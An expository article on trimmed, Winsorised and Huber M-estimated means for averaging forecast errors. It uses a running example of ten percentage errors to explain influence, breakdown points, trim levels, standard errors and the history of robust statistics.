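# Trimmed, Winsorised and M-estimated means for averaging forecast errors

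## How a few extreme errors can decide an average

To compare forecasting methods, evaluators usually average the errors between each method's predictions and what later happened, then prefer the method with the smallest average. Most use the arithmetic mean. One error of a thousand adds as much to a mean as a thousand errors of one, so a few very large errors can decide which method ranks first.

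Three well-known methods limit that effect. Trimming drops the most extreme values before averaging. Winsorising replaces each of them with a set limit. M-estimation, in the form that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, gives less weight to values far from the centre. All three belong to robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when part of the data breaks the usual assumptions. They work best on data that scatter evenly around a centre. Absolute and percentage errors hardly ever do, which causes most of the difficulty in applying these methods to forecast errors.

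### Errors, percentage errors and relative errors

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, as defined in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006). The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts in the other order, so a forecast above the actual value gives a positive error. The absolute error is the same under both conventions because it ignores the sign. The absolute percentage error (APE) is the absolute error divided by the absolute actual value, multiplied by 100.

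A relative error divides one method's error by that of a benchmark on the same data. A common benchmark is the random walk, or naive, forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, illustrate the relative error with an actual value of 115, a forecast of 120 and a random walk forecast of 105. The first row below uses their numbers, and the other two months are invented.

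| Month | Actual | Forecast | Error | APE | Benchmark forecast | Benchmark's absolute error | Relative error (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 120 | −5 | 4.3% | 105 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 115 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | −10 | 50% | 100 | 80 | 0.13 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) over the three months is 25/3, or about 8.3 units. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 21.4%, and the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE), the middle of the three APEs, is 10%. The forecast missed by ten units in both months 2 and 3, but the APE is five times as large in month 3 because the actual value was much lower. Relative errors can also compare averages. Dividing the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE of 35 gives a relative MAE of about 0.24.

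### Averaging over time and across series

The averages above run over time within one series. Most evaluations also average across series, often a great many. In *Forecast Error Measures*, for example, Davydenko and Fildes (2016) use 6,882 monthly observations on 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer.

Averaging raw errors creates a problem of scale across series, though not within one series, where every error has the same unit. Suppose one product sells 50 units a month and another 5,000, and both forecasts miss by 10%. The absolute errors are 5 and 500. Squaring them widens the gap to 25 against 250,000, which matters because two of the most common measures, the mean squared error (MSE) and its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), use squared errors.

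The best-known case of a few series deciding an average comes from the M-competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series in 1982. Arnold Zellner later claimed that the Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy report that when Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988, he found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings and the rest had little effect on them. *Forecasting and loss functions* (Fildes and Makridakis, 1988) likewise traced good MSE performance in the competition to a small number of series, and attributed this to the effects of scale.

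Chatfield returned to the point in one of the commentaries that Armstrong and Collopy (1992) answered in *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*. Chatfield considered it reasonable to compare methods by MSE on a single series, but warned that averaging raw MSE across series "can be disastrous". Chatfield also endorsed averaging over several starting dates within each series instead of relying on one. An extreme value can come from one bad month in a series or one bad series in a collection, and limiting single errors will generally give a different answer from limiting the averages of whole series.

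Armstrong and Collopy tested the stability of rankings by ranking 11 methods on five separate samples of 18 annual series from the M-competition, and 13 methods on five samples of quarterly series. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between samples averaged 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE. They were surprised that MdAPE, which uses the median instead of the mean, averaged only 0.40. Protection against extreme values therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, at least in samples this small.

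### Ten percentage errors

Percentage errors remove the units, but one of them can still outweigh all the others. The following ten APEs will serve as the standing example:

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 144

The ten errors sum to 200, so the mean (the MAPE) is 20%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 6.5%. Nine of the ten errors lie below the mean, and the last one makes up 72% of the total. The first nine sum to 56, so the mean is 5.6 plus a tenth of the last value.

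| Last value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 44 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 144 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 944 | 100 | 6.5 |

Suppose a rival method halves each of the first nine errors but has a tenth error of 180. Its mean error is 20.8, slightly worse than the first method's 20, even though it is twice as accurate in nine cases out of ten. Its median error is 3.25. Whether the rival is worse depends on what the tenth error represents, which can't be determined from these numbers alone.

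Squaring gives extreme errors even more weight. If an evaluator squares the ten APEs before averaging, the last one accounts for 98% of the sum. An example in *Error measures* shows how this can reverse a ranking. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is a constant 11, and the other rises and falls with demand but is always half a unit too low. The second forecast is better on both MAE (0.5 against 1) and MSE (0.25 against 1). If one actual value changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the second forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8) but now has the higher MSE (11.25 against 9).

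### Where extreme errors come from

Some extreme errors are recording mistakes. Ruiz-Gazen (2011), in *Robust Statistics*, notes that databases often contain gross errors from measuring or copying. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, describes one that reached the US Congress. A 1986 study for its Joint Economic Committee estimated that the richest 0.5% of families had held 25% of the country's wealth in 1963 and 35% in 1983. The 1983 survey had recorded one heavily weighted respondent's wealth as $200 million instead of $2 million. Correcting this lowered the 35% to 27% and removed most of the apparent rise. A misplaced digit can distort an average of forecast errors in the same way as it distorted this survey estimate.

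Other extremes come from tiny denominators. *Error measures* rewrites the MAPE as an average of absolute errors in which each weight is one divided by the actual value. A miss of one unit therefore counts a hundred times as much when the actual value is 1 as when it is 100. In the manufacturer's data, Davydenko and Fildes found many APEs above 100% and observed that large percentages often arise merely because the actual value is low. If the actual value is zero, the APE of any miss is infinite. This is no rarity: Hyndman and Koehler found exact zeros in the monthly stock returns of Disney and in the sales of a lubricant. (Small benchmark errors make relative errors explode in the same way.)

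The remaining extreme errors come from real events that the forecast missed, such as a drought that cuts a harvest or a currency that collapses in an afternoon. In these cases the recorded number is correct, so the forecast was off by that much.

Size alone does not reveal which of these explanations applies. An APE of 144% could arise in any of the following ways:

- A shop forecasts sales of 610 units and sells 600, but a clerk enters 250. The true APE is under 2%.
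- A dealer forecasts 0.61 tonnes of a rarely ordered chemical and sells 0.25. The miss is about a third of a tonne.
- An airport forecasts 6,100 passengers for a day on which a storm keeps all but 2,500 away.

Dropping the clerk's mistake brings the average closer to the truth, though correcting the entry would be better. With the chemical, the percentage error exaggerates a miss that may have cost almost nothing, so the main problem is the choice of measure. But storms will happen again and the method will presumably miss them again, so an average that leaves out the storm day only describes how the method performs when there are no storms.

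Researchers who favour limiting extreme errors accept that these errors sometimes matter. Armstrong recommends trimming error measures when comparing methods, possibly as far as the median, except when the outliers are of primary interest. Armstrong and Collopy list weather disasters, electricity shortages and the cash flow of a financially weak company as settings where large errors have disproportionate effects. The finance researcher Stephen Taylor went further in a commentary, arguing that forecasters of market prices would regard trimming as dubious because sudden price changes are real and have important practical consequences.

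A much older example shows how a score can improve when a forecaster stops predicting rare events. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, supplied data on 934 tornado forecasts. As Armstrong recounts, 917 were correct, or 98.2%. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.5% but missed all 14 tornadoes, 11 of which Finley had predicted.

### Samples, targets and skewness

The errors an evaluator has measured are a sample from a population, which is the much larger set of errors the method would make if it kept forecasting under the same conditions. The ten APEs matter as evidence about that population. A sample average estimates a feature of the population, called the average's target. The target of a sample mean is the population mean, and the target of a sample median is the population median.

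If the population were symmetric, with values spread equally around a centre, its mean and median would coincide and the choice between them would matter much less. A skewed population has a longer tail on one side. In a right-skewed population, that tail consists of large values, which usually pull the mean above the median, as in the ten APEs.

Absolute errors are right-skewed even when the signed errors are symmetric. For example, the signed errors −8, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 have a mean and median of zero. Their absolute values are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8 and 8, with a mean of 3.5 and a median of 2.5. Most of these values are close to zero and none can fall below it, so the only long tail is on the right. When errors are normally distributed around zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 standard deviations and the median absolute error is about 0.67.

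Expressing errors as percentages usually makes them more skewed. When actual values and forecasts are both positive, a forecast that is too low always misses by less than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Low actual values stretch the upper tail further.

A long tail also makes the sample mean vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose 99% of the APEs in a population equal 6 and 1% equal 1,000, so the population mean is 15.9. About 90% of samples of ten errors contain no large error and have a mean of exactly 6. The rest have a mean of 105 or more, so no sample of ten has a mean close to 15.9. The sample mean is still unbiased, because its average over all possible samples equals the population mean. An average's bias is its expected value minus its target, which is the population mean unless stated otherwise. Robust averages vary less from sample to sample, but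 they are generally biased for the population mean when errors are skewed.

### Influence and breakdown

An average is resistant if a small part of the data, however extreme, can move it only a little. Two measures make this precise, one for the effect of a single value and one for the effect of many.

Influence describes the effect of one value on an average. Ruiz-Gazen introduces it by adding an observation *x* to a sample of *n* values and dividing the change in the average by the new value's share of the enlarged sample, 1/(*n* + 1). For the mean, the result is *x* minus the old mean, which grows without limit as *x* grows. An eleventh APE of 240 would move the mean of the running example from 20 to 40, but the median only from 6.5 to 7. An eleventh APE of 8 or of 8 million would move the median by the same amount, so the median's influence is bounded.

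The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can push an average arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/*n*, since one bad value is enough. For the median it is 50%. If four of the ten APEs are replaced by enormous numbers, the two middle values still come from the six good ones. Replacing a fifth makes one of the middle values enormous, and therefore also the median, which is the mean of the two.

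Resistance to outliers reduces precision when the data are well behaved. Ruiz-Gazen notes that on normally distributed data without outliers, the mean needs only 64% as many observations as the median for the same precision. For data from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the median is twice as efficient as the mean. An average between the two is appealing because it might keep much of the mean's precision on ordinary errors without letting one value of 144 determine the result.

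## Trimmed and Winsorised means

Both averages begin with sorted data. Write *x*₁ for the smallest value and *x*ₙ for the largest, and let *k* be the number of values to treat as extreme at each end. The definitions in the software manual page *Trimmed and Winsorized Means* then amount to:

Trimmed mean = (*x*ₖ₊₁ + … + *x*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*n* − 2*k*)

Winsorised mean = (*k* × *x*ₖ₊₁ + [*x*ₖ₊₁ + … + *x*ₙ₋ₖ] + *k* × *x*ₙ₋ₖ) / *n*

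Trimming averages only the values that survive. Winsorising keeps all *n* places but fills the *k* lowest with copies of the smallest survivor and the *k* highest with copies of the largest. For the ten APEs with *k* = 1, or 10% per end, the steps are:

1. Sort the values: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 144.
2. To trim, drop 2 and 144. The other eight sum to 54, so the trimmed mean is 54/8 = 6.75.
3. To Winsorise, change 2 to 3 and 144 to 12. The ten values now sum to 69, so the Winsorised mean is 69/10 = 6.9.

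Both results are close to the median of 6.5 and far below the mean of 20, and neither would change if the 144 were 1,440. Both formulas give the mean when *k* = 0 and the median when *k* = 4, which leaves only the two middle values.

Evaluators usually choose a percentage instead of a count, and the percentage may not correspond to a whole number of values. According to MedCalc's *Calculation of Trimmed Mean, SE and confidence interval*, R, SPSS and Excel round the count down while SAS rounds it up. Ruiz-Gazen describes a compromise that gives the outermost remaining values a fractional weight. Trimming ten values by 5% per end means dropping half a value, so the same "5% trimmed mean" of the ten APEs is 20 with rounding down, 6.75 with rounding up and 14.1 with half weights. The discrepancy fades in large samples. (Some authors also quote the total share dropped, so their 10% is 5% per end.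 Percentages here are per end.)

### Where the limits come from

Winsorising by rank replaced the 144 with the next value down, 12. An evaluator can instead fix the limit in advance, for example by counting any APE above 100 as 100. The mean of the ten APEs is then 15.6.

The choice between limiting errors by rank and at a fixed value matters when comparing two methods. The rival in the earlier example halves the first nine errors but has a tenth error of 180. Winsorising by rank reduces that error to 6 and the first method's 144 to 12. The rival's larger miss therefore adds half as much to its average, only because its other errors are smaller. A fixed limit of 100 reduces both misses to 100, giving averages of 12.8 for the rival and 15.6 for the first method. However, whoever sets the limit must justify it, and a limit that suits percentage errors does not carry over to errors in tonnes.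 Fixed limits are therefore easier to apply to error ratios, which have no unit.

A limit can also depend on how far a value lies from the centre, relative to the spread of the data. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* (2021) studies an average of this kind. Suppose the limits lie on either side of the median, at three times the values' median distance from it. For the ten APEs that median distance is 2.5, so the limits are −1 and 14. Only the 144 changes, to 14, and the mean becomes 7. Unlike Winsorising by rank, this rule can alter many values at one end and none at the other. Tukey (1962), in *The Future of Data Analysis*, called for such "tailoring", arguing that sensible people discard more observations from some samples than from others.

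Rank-based methods can also treat the two tails differently. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) defines the trimmed mean with a separate count for each tail. Dropping only the largest APE gives 56/9 (about 6.2), and capping only the largest gives 6.8. A very small absolute error does no damage to the average, so one-sided limits look natural, but dropping small errors partly offsets the downward pull of dropping large ones. Without that offset, the one-sided trimmed mean here falls below even the median.

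Other fields routinely use one-sided versions. A package guide on R-universe, a repository for the R language, drops only the longest 5% of hospital stays before averaging. This introduces some bias in estimating the population mean but often reduces the total error. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, points out that engineers who test product lifetimes use a one-sided Winsorised mean without intending to. They stop the test before every item has failed and count each surviving item at the lifetime it had reached.

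The word "truncated" has several meanings. Hampel and many other statisticians use "trimmed" and "truncated" as synonyms for dropping values. When epidemiologists truncate the weights in an analysis, however, they usually reset the largest ones to a percentile, which is Winsorising. Engineers call the same operation clipping. In the study of incomplete data, a truncated sample lacks the values beyond a limit, whereas a censored sample records that they passed it. Winsorising thus treats extreme values much as if they were censored. From here on, "truncated mean" refers to a trimmed mean.

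### Why a dropped value still has influence

A value still influences the trimmed mean after trimming drops it. Varying the tenth APE while keeping the first nine fixed shows why.

| Tenth value | Trimmed mean | Winsorised mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 6.38 | 6.3 |
| 12 | 6.75 | 6.9 |
| 144 | 6.75 | 6.9 |

Trimming drops the 12 when the tenth value is 6, but keeps the 12 and drops the 144 when the tenth value is 144. An extreme value thus affects the trimmed mean by causing an ordinary value to be kept, and the result is the same as if the 144 had counted as 12. In this example the trimmed mean is always (42 + x)/8, where x is the tenth value limited to the range from 2 to 12.

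The general formula comes from following the quantiles. Let α be the share dropped at each end, *a* and *b* the quantiles where the dropping starts, and *F*(*y*) the share of the population at or below *y*. Now mix in a tiny extra share of values, all equal to *x*. Quantiles above *x* move down a little and quantiles below *x* move up. The trimmed mean averages the quantiles between *a* and *b*, so its own movement comes from adding up theirs. Per unit of added share, they add up to the area under *F* between *a* and *b*, minus the length of the part of that interval lying above *x*. Only this length depends on *x*. It shrinks one for one as *x* rises from *a* to *b*, and it stays constant when *x* moves outside them. The influence is therefore

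(*w*(*x*) − *W*) / (1 − 2α)

where *w*(*x*) is *x* after capping at *a* and *b*, and *W* is the Winsorised mean of the population. The divisor reflects the smaller number of survivors, just as the ten APEs gave a divisor of 8 instead of 10.

The Winsorised mean has a less convenient influence function, with jumps at both limits. Its sum includes copies of the two limits, which also depend on *x*. A new value just below *b* lowers *b* slightly, while one just above *b* raises it, and all the values capped at *b* move with it. The influence therefore jumps at *b* by α divided by the population's density there, and there is a similar jump at *a*. The table shows a small-sample version of this. The Winsorised mean rises twice as fast between 9 and 12 as between 6 and 9, because in the higher range the tenth value sets the limit and counts twice.

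For normally distributed data with 10% of values trimmed or Winsorised at each end, the limits lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. A value beyond the upper limit has an influence of 1.60 on the trimmed mean. Its influence on the Winsorised mean rises to 1.28 at the limit and then jumps to 1.85, so a distant outlier distorts the Winsorised mean more than the trimmed mean. The jump is larger where data are sparse, as in the upper tail of percentage errors. A limit fixed in advance produces no jump because it doesn't depend on the data.

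Tukey had preferred Winsorising because he expected it to reduce the influence of extreme values without discarding them. Several years later it turned out that trimming does this, a result Huber (2002) calls counter-intuitive in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. Huber's own M-estimator also caps influence without a jump.

### How many bad values each average tolerates

With *k* values dropped or replaced at each end, *k* + 1 bad values on one side are enough to ruin either average, so the breakdown point is (*k* + 1)/*n*. In large samples this is close to α. (The textbook section *Robust estimators* counts the largest harmless share instead of the smallest harmful one, so its breakdown point for the ordinary mean is 0 and not 1/*n*.)

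For the ten APEs and *k* = 1, two bad values are enough to distort both means. If the 12 becomes 1,200 and the 144 stays, trimming drops the 1,200 but keeps the 144, and the trimmed mean rises to 23.25. The Winsorised mean rises to 33.3 because Winsorising replaces the 1,200 with a second 144.

Absolute errors cannot be negative, so bad values occur only at the upper end, and trimming the lower end adds no protection against them. An evaluator who trims 10% from each end therefore discards a fifth of the data to guard against a tenth of it being far too large.

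Limits based on distance from the median give a much higher breakdown point. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* reports a value of about one half, the best possible, for a mean with limits of this kind. With a fixed cap of 100, the average APE cannot exceed 100 however many values are bad, though an average close to the cap would carry little information.

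Below the breakdown point, false values can still shift the trimmed mean, but only by a limited amount. In the shop example, a clerk's mistake turned an APE of 1.7 into 144. If the other nine APEs are correct, the mistake raised the trimmed mean from 5.5 to 6.75, because the 144 was trimmed from the top instead of the 12. It raised the ordinary mean from 5.8 to 20. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* applies the same idea to deliberately corrupted data. If trimming drops at least as many values at each end as an adversary has altered, the result can still be related to trimmed means of the clean sample.

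### Standard errors

A standard error estimates how much an average would vary from sample to sample. The influence formula implies that, in large samples, the trimmed mean behaves like an average of capped values multiplied by 1/(1 − 2α). Its standard error is therefore the standard deviation of the capped values divided by (1 − 2α)√*n*, where 1 − 2α is the share of values kept. *The Empirical Edgeworth Expansion for a Studentized Trimmed Mean* (2011) uses this scaling for independent observations.

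John Tukey and Donald McLaughlin turned the idea into a practical method in 1963. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure* still uses their version, which has a small-sample adjustment. For the ten APEs it works as follows:

1. Winsorise the sample to 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 12, with a mean of 6.9.
2. Add up the squared deviations from 6.9, which gives 100.9.
3. Divide by (*n* − 2*k*)(*n* − 2*k* − 1), here 8 × 7 = 56, and take the square root. The standard error is 1.34.

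With Student's *t* distribution on *n* − 2*k* − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval around 6.75 runs from about 3.6 to 9.9. This interval is for the population's trimmed mean and, with data this skewed, should not be used for the population mean. It also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for consecutive forecasts of one series.

The common shortcut of treating the eight survivors as the whole sample understates the standard error. Their standard deviation is 2.92, and dividing it by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 1.03, almost a quarter too small. This calculation measures how the survivors scatter between the cut-offs but doesn't account for movement in the cut-offs themselves. If another sample contained more large errors, both cut-offs would tend to rise, and the survivors would rise with them. Even in large samples, the shortcut's standard error is about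 28% too small for normal data trimmed by 10% at each end.

The ordinary mean of the ten APEs has a standard error of 13.8, nearly all of it due to the APE of 144. This standard error is ten times that of the trimmed mean.

### Winsor, Tukey and the contaminated normal

Tukey named Winsorising after Charles Winsor, an engineer who became a biostatistician. *The Future of Data Analysis* recounts that when Tukey met him in 1941, Winsor already had the habit of changing an outlier to the nearest value that he did not seriously suspect. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) quotes Tukey's explanation that the size of a wild observation is untrustworthy, but its direction deserves attention.

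Wilfrid Dixon, who worked with Tukey at Princeton, studied normal samples with the extreme values missing. In *Simplified Estimation from Censored Normal Samples* (1960), he found that averages with simple weights were almost as precise as those with the best possible weights. Tukey gave figures for samples of 11 with two values trimmed or Winsorised at each end. On normal data with a variance of one, the variance is 0.091 for the plain mean, 0.095 for the Winsorised mean and 0.102 for the trimmed mean. On data from the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely long tails, the plain mean has infinite variance and the other two do not. Tukey presumed that trimming would do better than Winsorising there, which is consistent with Winsorising giving distant outliers more influence.

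Few people would expect Cauchy data in practice, so Tukey's milder 1960 example was more persuasive. It mixes two normal populations with the same centre, one three times as spread out as the other. When the wider population supplies 10% of the values, the mixture looks nearly normal. But Hampel reports that the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, meaning the best method could match its precision with 70% of the data. A mean with 6% trimmed keeps an efficiency above about 95% when the wider population supplies anywhere from zero to 10% of the values.

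The effect on measures of spread is more drastic. On purely normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. According to Kafadar, contamination of 0.0018, or about two values in a thousand, is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient. Tukey originally printed this figure as 0.018, and Huber corrected it. For forecast errors centred on zero, the same comparison applies to the MAE and the RMSE as estimates of spread.

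### Choosing the trim level for symmetric data

The best trim level depends on how heavy the population's tails are. Applying the influence formula to three symmetric populations gives the following large-sample variances, each multiplied by *n*. The contaminated normal is Tukey's, with 10% of observations drawn from the wider component. Lower values are better, and only values in the same column should be compared.

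| Average | Normal | Contaminated normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 5% trimmed | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.65 |
| 10% trimmed | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 25% trimmed | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.00 |

No row is best in every column. Values in the tails of a normal population carry useful information about its centre, so dropping any of them loses precision. In a Laplace population they carry so little that the median is the most precise. Light trimming is appealing because it loses little precision when it isn't needed. Trimming 10% from each end raises the variance by 6% on normal data and lowers it by 28% on the contaminated data.

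An evaluator doesn't know which column applies. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, faced this problem when averaging the changes that a manufacturer's staff had made to statistical forecasts. They cite advice that 5% trimming generally works well for symmetric distributions, but chose 2% to avoid a substantial bias in case theirs was skewed. With 2% trimming, the staff's upward changes raised forecasts by about 51% on average and the downward ones cut them by about 25%. For trimmed MAPEs, Davydenko and Fildes observe that researchers usually choose the trimming level by experience and experiment, and that the choice remains subjective.

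The right amount of trimming also depends on how many bad values to expect. Hampel collected reports from industry, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". If wrong values fall equally on both sides, trimming 5% from each end can handle 10% wrong values. With absolute errors, large mistakes all end up at the top, so the same trim would leave half of them in. Heavy trimming isn't a safe default either, because it throws away good data. Huber considers it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use one below 5%.

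Tukey worried less about the exact level. In a note that Huber summarises, he advised computing both an ordinary and a robust result, and thinking hard when they differ enough to matter, as a mean of 20 and a trimmed mean of 6.75 do.

All of these comparisons assume symmetry. Tukey started with symmetric distributions because every equally trimmed mean then estimates the same quantity as the median, so the trim level affects only precision. With skewed errors, the trim level also changes the quantity being estimated, so comparing variances is no longer enough to choose between trimmed means.

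## Huber's M-estimator

The mean can be defined as the value of *t* that minimises the sum of squared deviations, Σ(*x* − *t*)², and the median as the value that minimises the sum of absolute deviations, Σ|*x* − *t*|.

Setting the derivative of each sum to zero shows how much each value affects the result. For the sum of squares, the deviations must add up to zero. The mean of the ten APEs is 20, so the APE of 144 has a deviation of +124, which offsets the other nine deviations combined. For the sum of absolute deviations, only the sign of each deviation matters, so as many values must lie above *t* as below it. Any *t* between 6 and 7 satisfies this for the ten APEs, and 6.5 is the conventional choice.

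Huber's compromise treats small deviations as the mean does and large ones as the median does. Write *u* for the deviation *x* − *t* and *c* for the distance at which the treatment changes. The penalty to minimise is

ρ(*u*) = *u*²/2 if |*u*| ≤ *c*, and *c*|*u*| − *c*²/2 if |*u*| > *c*

Subtracting *c*²/2 makes the two pieces meet at *c*. (This penalty is the Huber loss, which forecasters also apply to single forecasts.) Its derivative, usually written ψ, is the deviation after capping:

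ψ(*u*) = *u* if |*u*| ≤ *c*, and +*c* or −*c* beyond

The Huber M-estimate is the *t* at which these capped deviations sum to zero. It is also a weighted mean in which each value has weight ψ(*u*)/*u*, which is 1 within the cap and *c*/|*u*| beyond it. A value at ten times the cap distance therefore gets a tenth of the full weight. The estimate is the mean when the cap is very large and approaches the median as the cap nears zero.

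The M stands for "maximum-likelihood type". A maximum-likelihood estimate is the value under which the observed data would have been most probable. Wu (1984) shows in *A (Not So) Quick and Dirty Look at Robust M-Estimation* that this is the mean for normal data and the median for Laplace data. In maximum likelihood, the assumed distribution determines the penalty on each observation's deviation from the estimate. M-estimation keeps the method but lets the statistician choose the penalty freely.

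### Setting the cap

The effect of a fixed cap depends on the units of the data. Suppose an evaluator chooses a cap of 5 for APEs in percent, and a colleague applies the same cap to the same errors written as fractions, which range from 0.02 to 1.44. No fraction lies more than 5 from the centre, so the colleague gets the ordinary mean. To prevent this, statisticians first estimate the spread of the data and then set the cap at a multiple of it. Huber's estimate then changes with the units exactly as the data do.

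The standard deviation is a poor choice of spread because an outlier inflates it. For the ten APEs it is 43.7, almost entirely because of the 144. A cap based on it would be so wide that the Huber estimate would be 12.7, above nine of the ten errors. The usual choice is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. Half of normally distributed values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745, or multiplying it by 1.4826, makes it match the standard deviation on normal data.

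The usual multiple, or tuning constant, is 1.345. The reason for this odd number is its efficiency on normal data. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, give the large-sample variance of an M-estimator, which for a single average and Huber's ψ comes to

variance × *n* = (average of ψ²) / (share of values within the cap)²

For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a cap of 1.345, the average of ψ² is 0.710 and the share within the cap is 0.821. The result is 1.053, against 1 for the mean, which is an efficiency of 95%. The same calculation for other constants gives:

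| Tuning constant | Share of normal values beyond the cap | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 100% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 1 | 32% | 90% |
| 1.345 | 18% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 99% |

The 95% efficiency target is a convention. *Robust Regression in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018) explains that smaller constants give more resistance to outliers but lower efficiency when errors are normal, and that users generally want this efficiency to be reasonably high. Percentage errors are far from normal, so for them 1.345 is only the customary setting and does not guarantee 95% efficiency.

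### The ten APEs step by step

1. The median is 6.5.
2. The distances from it, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 137.5. Their median, the MAD, is 2.5.
3. The scale is 2.5 × 1.4826 = 3.71.
4. The cap is 1.345 × 3.71 = 4.99.
5. If the centre is near 6.5, only the 12 and the 144 lie more than 4.99 away, both on the upper side. The other eight values sum to 44, so the capped deviations sum to zero when 44 − 8*t* + 2 × 4.99 = 0.
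6. This gives *t* = (44 + 2 × 4.99)/8 = 6.75.
7. As a check, the limits around 6.75 are 1.76 and 11.73. The values from 2 to 9 lie between them and the other two do not, as step 5 assumed.

The trimmed mean was also 6.75, but this is a coincidence.

Step 5 required a guess about which values to cap. Software avoids guessing by using the weights, in a procedure called iteratively reweighted least squares. It starts from a rough centre, computes each value's weight, takes the weighted mean as the new centre and repeats until the centre stops moving. Starting from the median, the 12 is 5.5 away and gets a weight of 4.99/5.5 = 0.906. The 144 is 137.5 away and gets 0.036. The weighted mean is therefore

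(44 + 0.906 × 12 + 0.036 × 144) / (8 + 0.906 + 0.036) = 6.72

| Round | Centre before | Weight of the 12 | Weight of the 144 | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.500 | 0.906 | 0.036 | 6.720 |
| 2 | 6.720 | 0.944 | 0.036 | 6.743 |
| 3 | 6.743 | 0.948 | 0.036 | 6.746 |

With the same cap, starting from the mean of 20 takes a little longer (8.56, then 6.96, then 6.77) but leads to the same answer. Huber's penalty is convex (bowl-shaped), so the sum has no separate low points where the procedure could get stuck. Some versions also recompute the scale around each new centre, but that changes nothing here because the median distance from 6.75 is still 2.5.

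Putting sample averages into the variance formula gives a standard error of 1.28, close to the trimmed mean's 1.34. However, Fox and Weisberg warn that such standard errors are unreliable in small samples. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, add that for asymmetric data the correct variance is much more complicated and depends on how the scale was estimated.

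### Capping by distance instead of by rank

The Huber estimate is closely related to Winsorising, because it equals the mean of the data after every value beyond the limits is replaced by the nearer limit. For the ten APEs, the 12 and the 144 both become 11.73, and the mean of the ten values is 6.75.

Like the earlier limits based on distance from the median, Huber's cap does not apply to a fixed share of cases. Here it changed two values at the top and none at the bottom. This flexibility matters most when bad values collect at one end, as they do with absolute errors. The next table replaces the 12 with 1,200, then also the 9 with 900, and then also the 8 with 800. The trimmed and Winsorised means use *k* = 1.

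| Very large values | Trimmed mean | Winsorised mean | Huber estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 6.75 | 6.9 | 6.75 |
| 144 and 1,200 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 6.75 |
| 144, 900 and 1,200 | 135 | 198 | 7.56 |
| 144, 800, 900 and 1,200 | 234 | 277 | 9.82 |

The Huber estimate rises slowly in the last two rows because more values have the maximum upward influence and because the MAD grows from 2.5 to 4, which widens the cap. If the 7 also becomes 700, the median jumps to 75 and the Huber estimate to 124. Because it uses the median and MAD, the estimator has a breakdown point of 50%, like the median. A trimmed mean could reach 50% only by trimming almost all the values.

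The two methods perform much more similarly on symmetric data. An observation's influence on the Huber estimator is its capped deviation divided by the share of observations within the cap. Its influence on the trimmed mean is the same if both methods have the same limits. On normal data, a constant of 1.345 therefore corresponds to trimming 8.9% from each end. For the three populations in the earlier comparison of trim levels, the Huber estimator's variance is 1.05 on normal data, 1.30 on the contaminated normal and 1.43 on Laplace data. Each is equal to or slightly below the variance of the 10% trimmed mean. An evaluator with large and roughly symmetric samples has little reason to prefer one method over the other, though the trimmed mean is easier to explain.

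### A scale of zero

If more than half the errors are equal, the MAD is zero, because those errors all equal the median. The cap is then also zero, and any formula that divides by the MAD fails.

The MAD can easily be zero for slow-moving products. Suppose a shop forecasts zero sales of a spare part every month, and the absolute errors over ten months are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. The mean is 2, but the median and the MAD are both zero. Software that falls back on the median when the MAD is zero would report a typical error of zero for a forecast that missed every sale.

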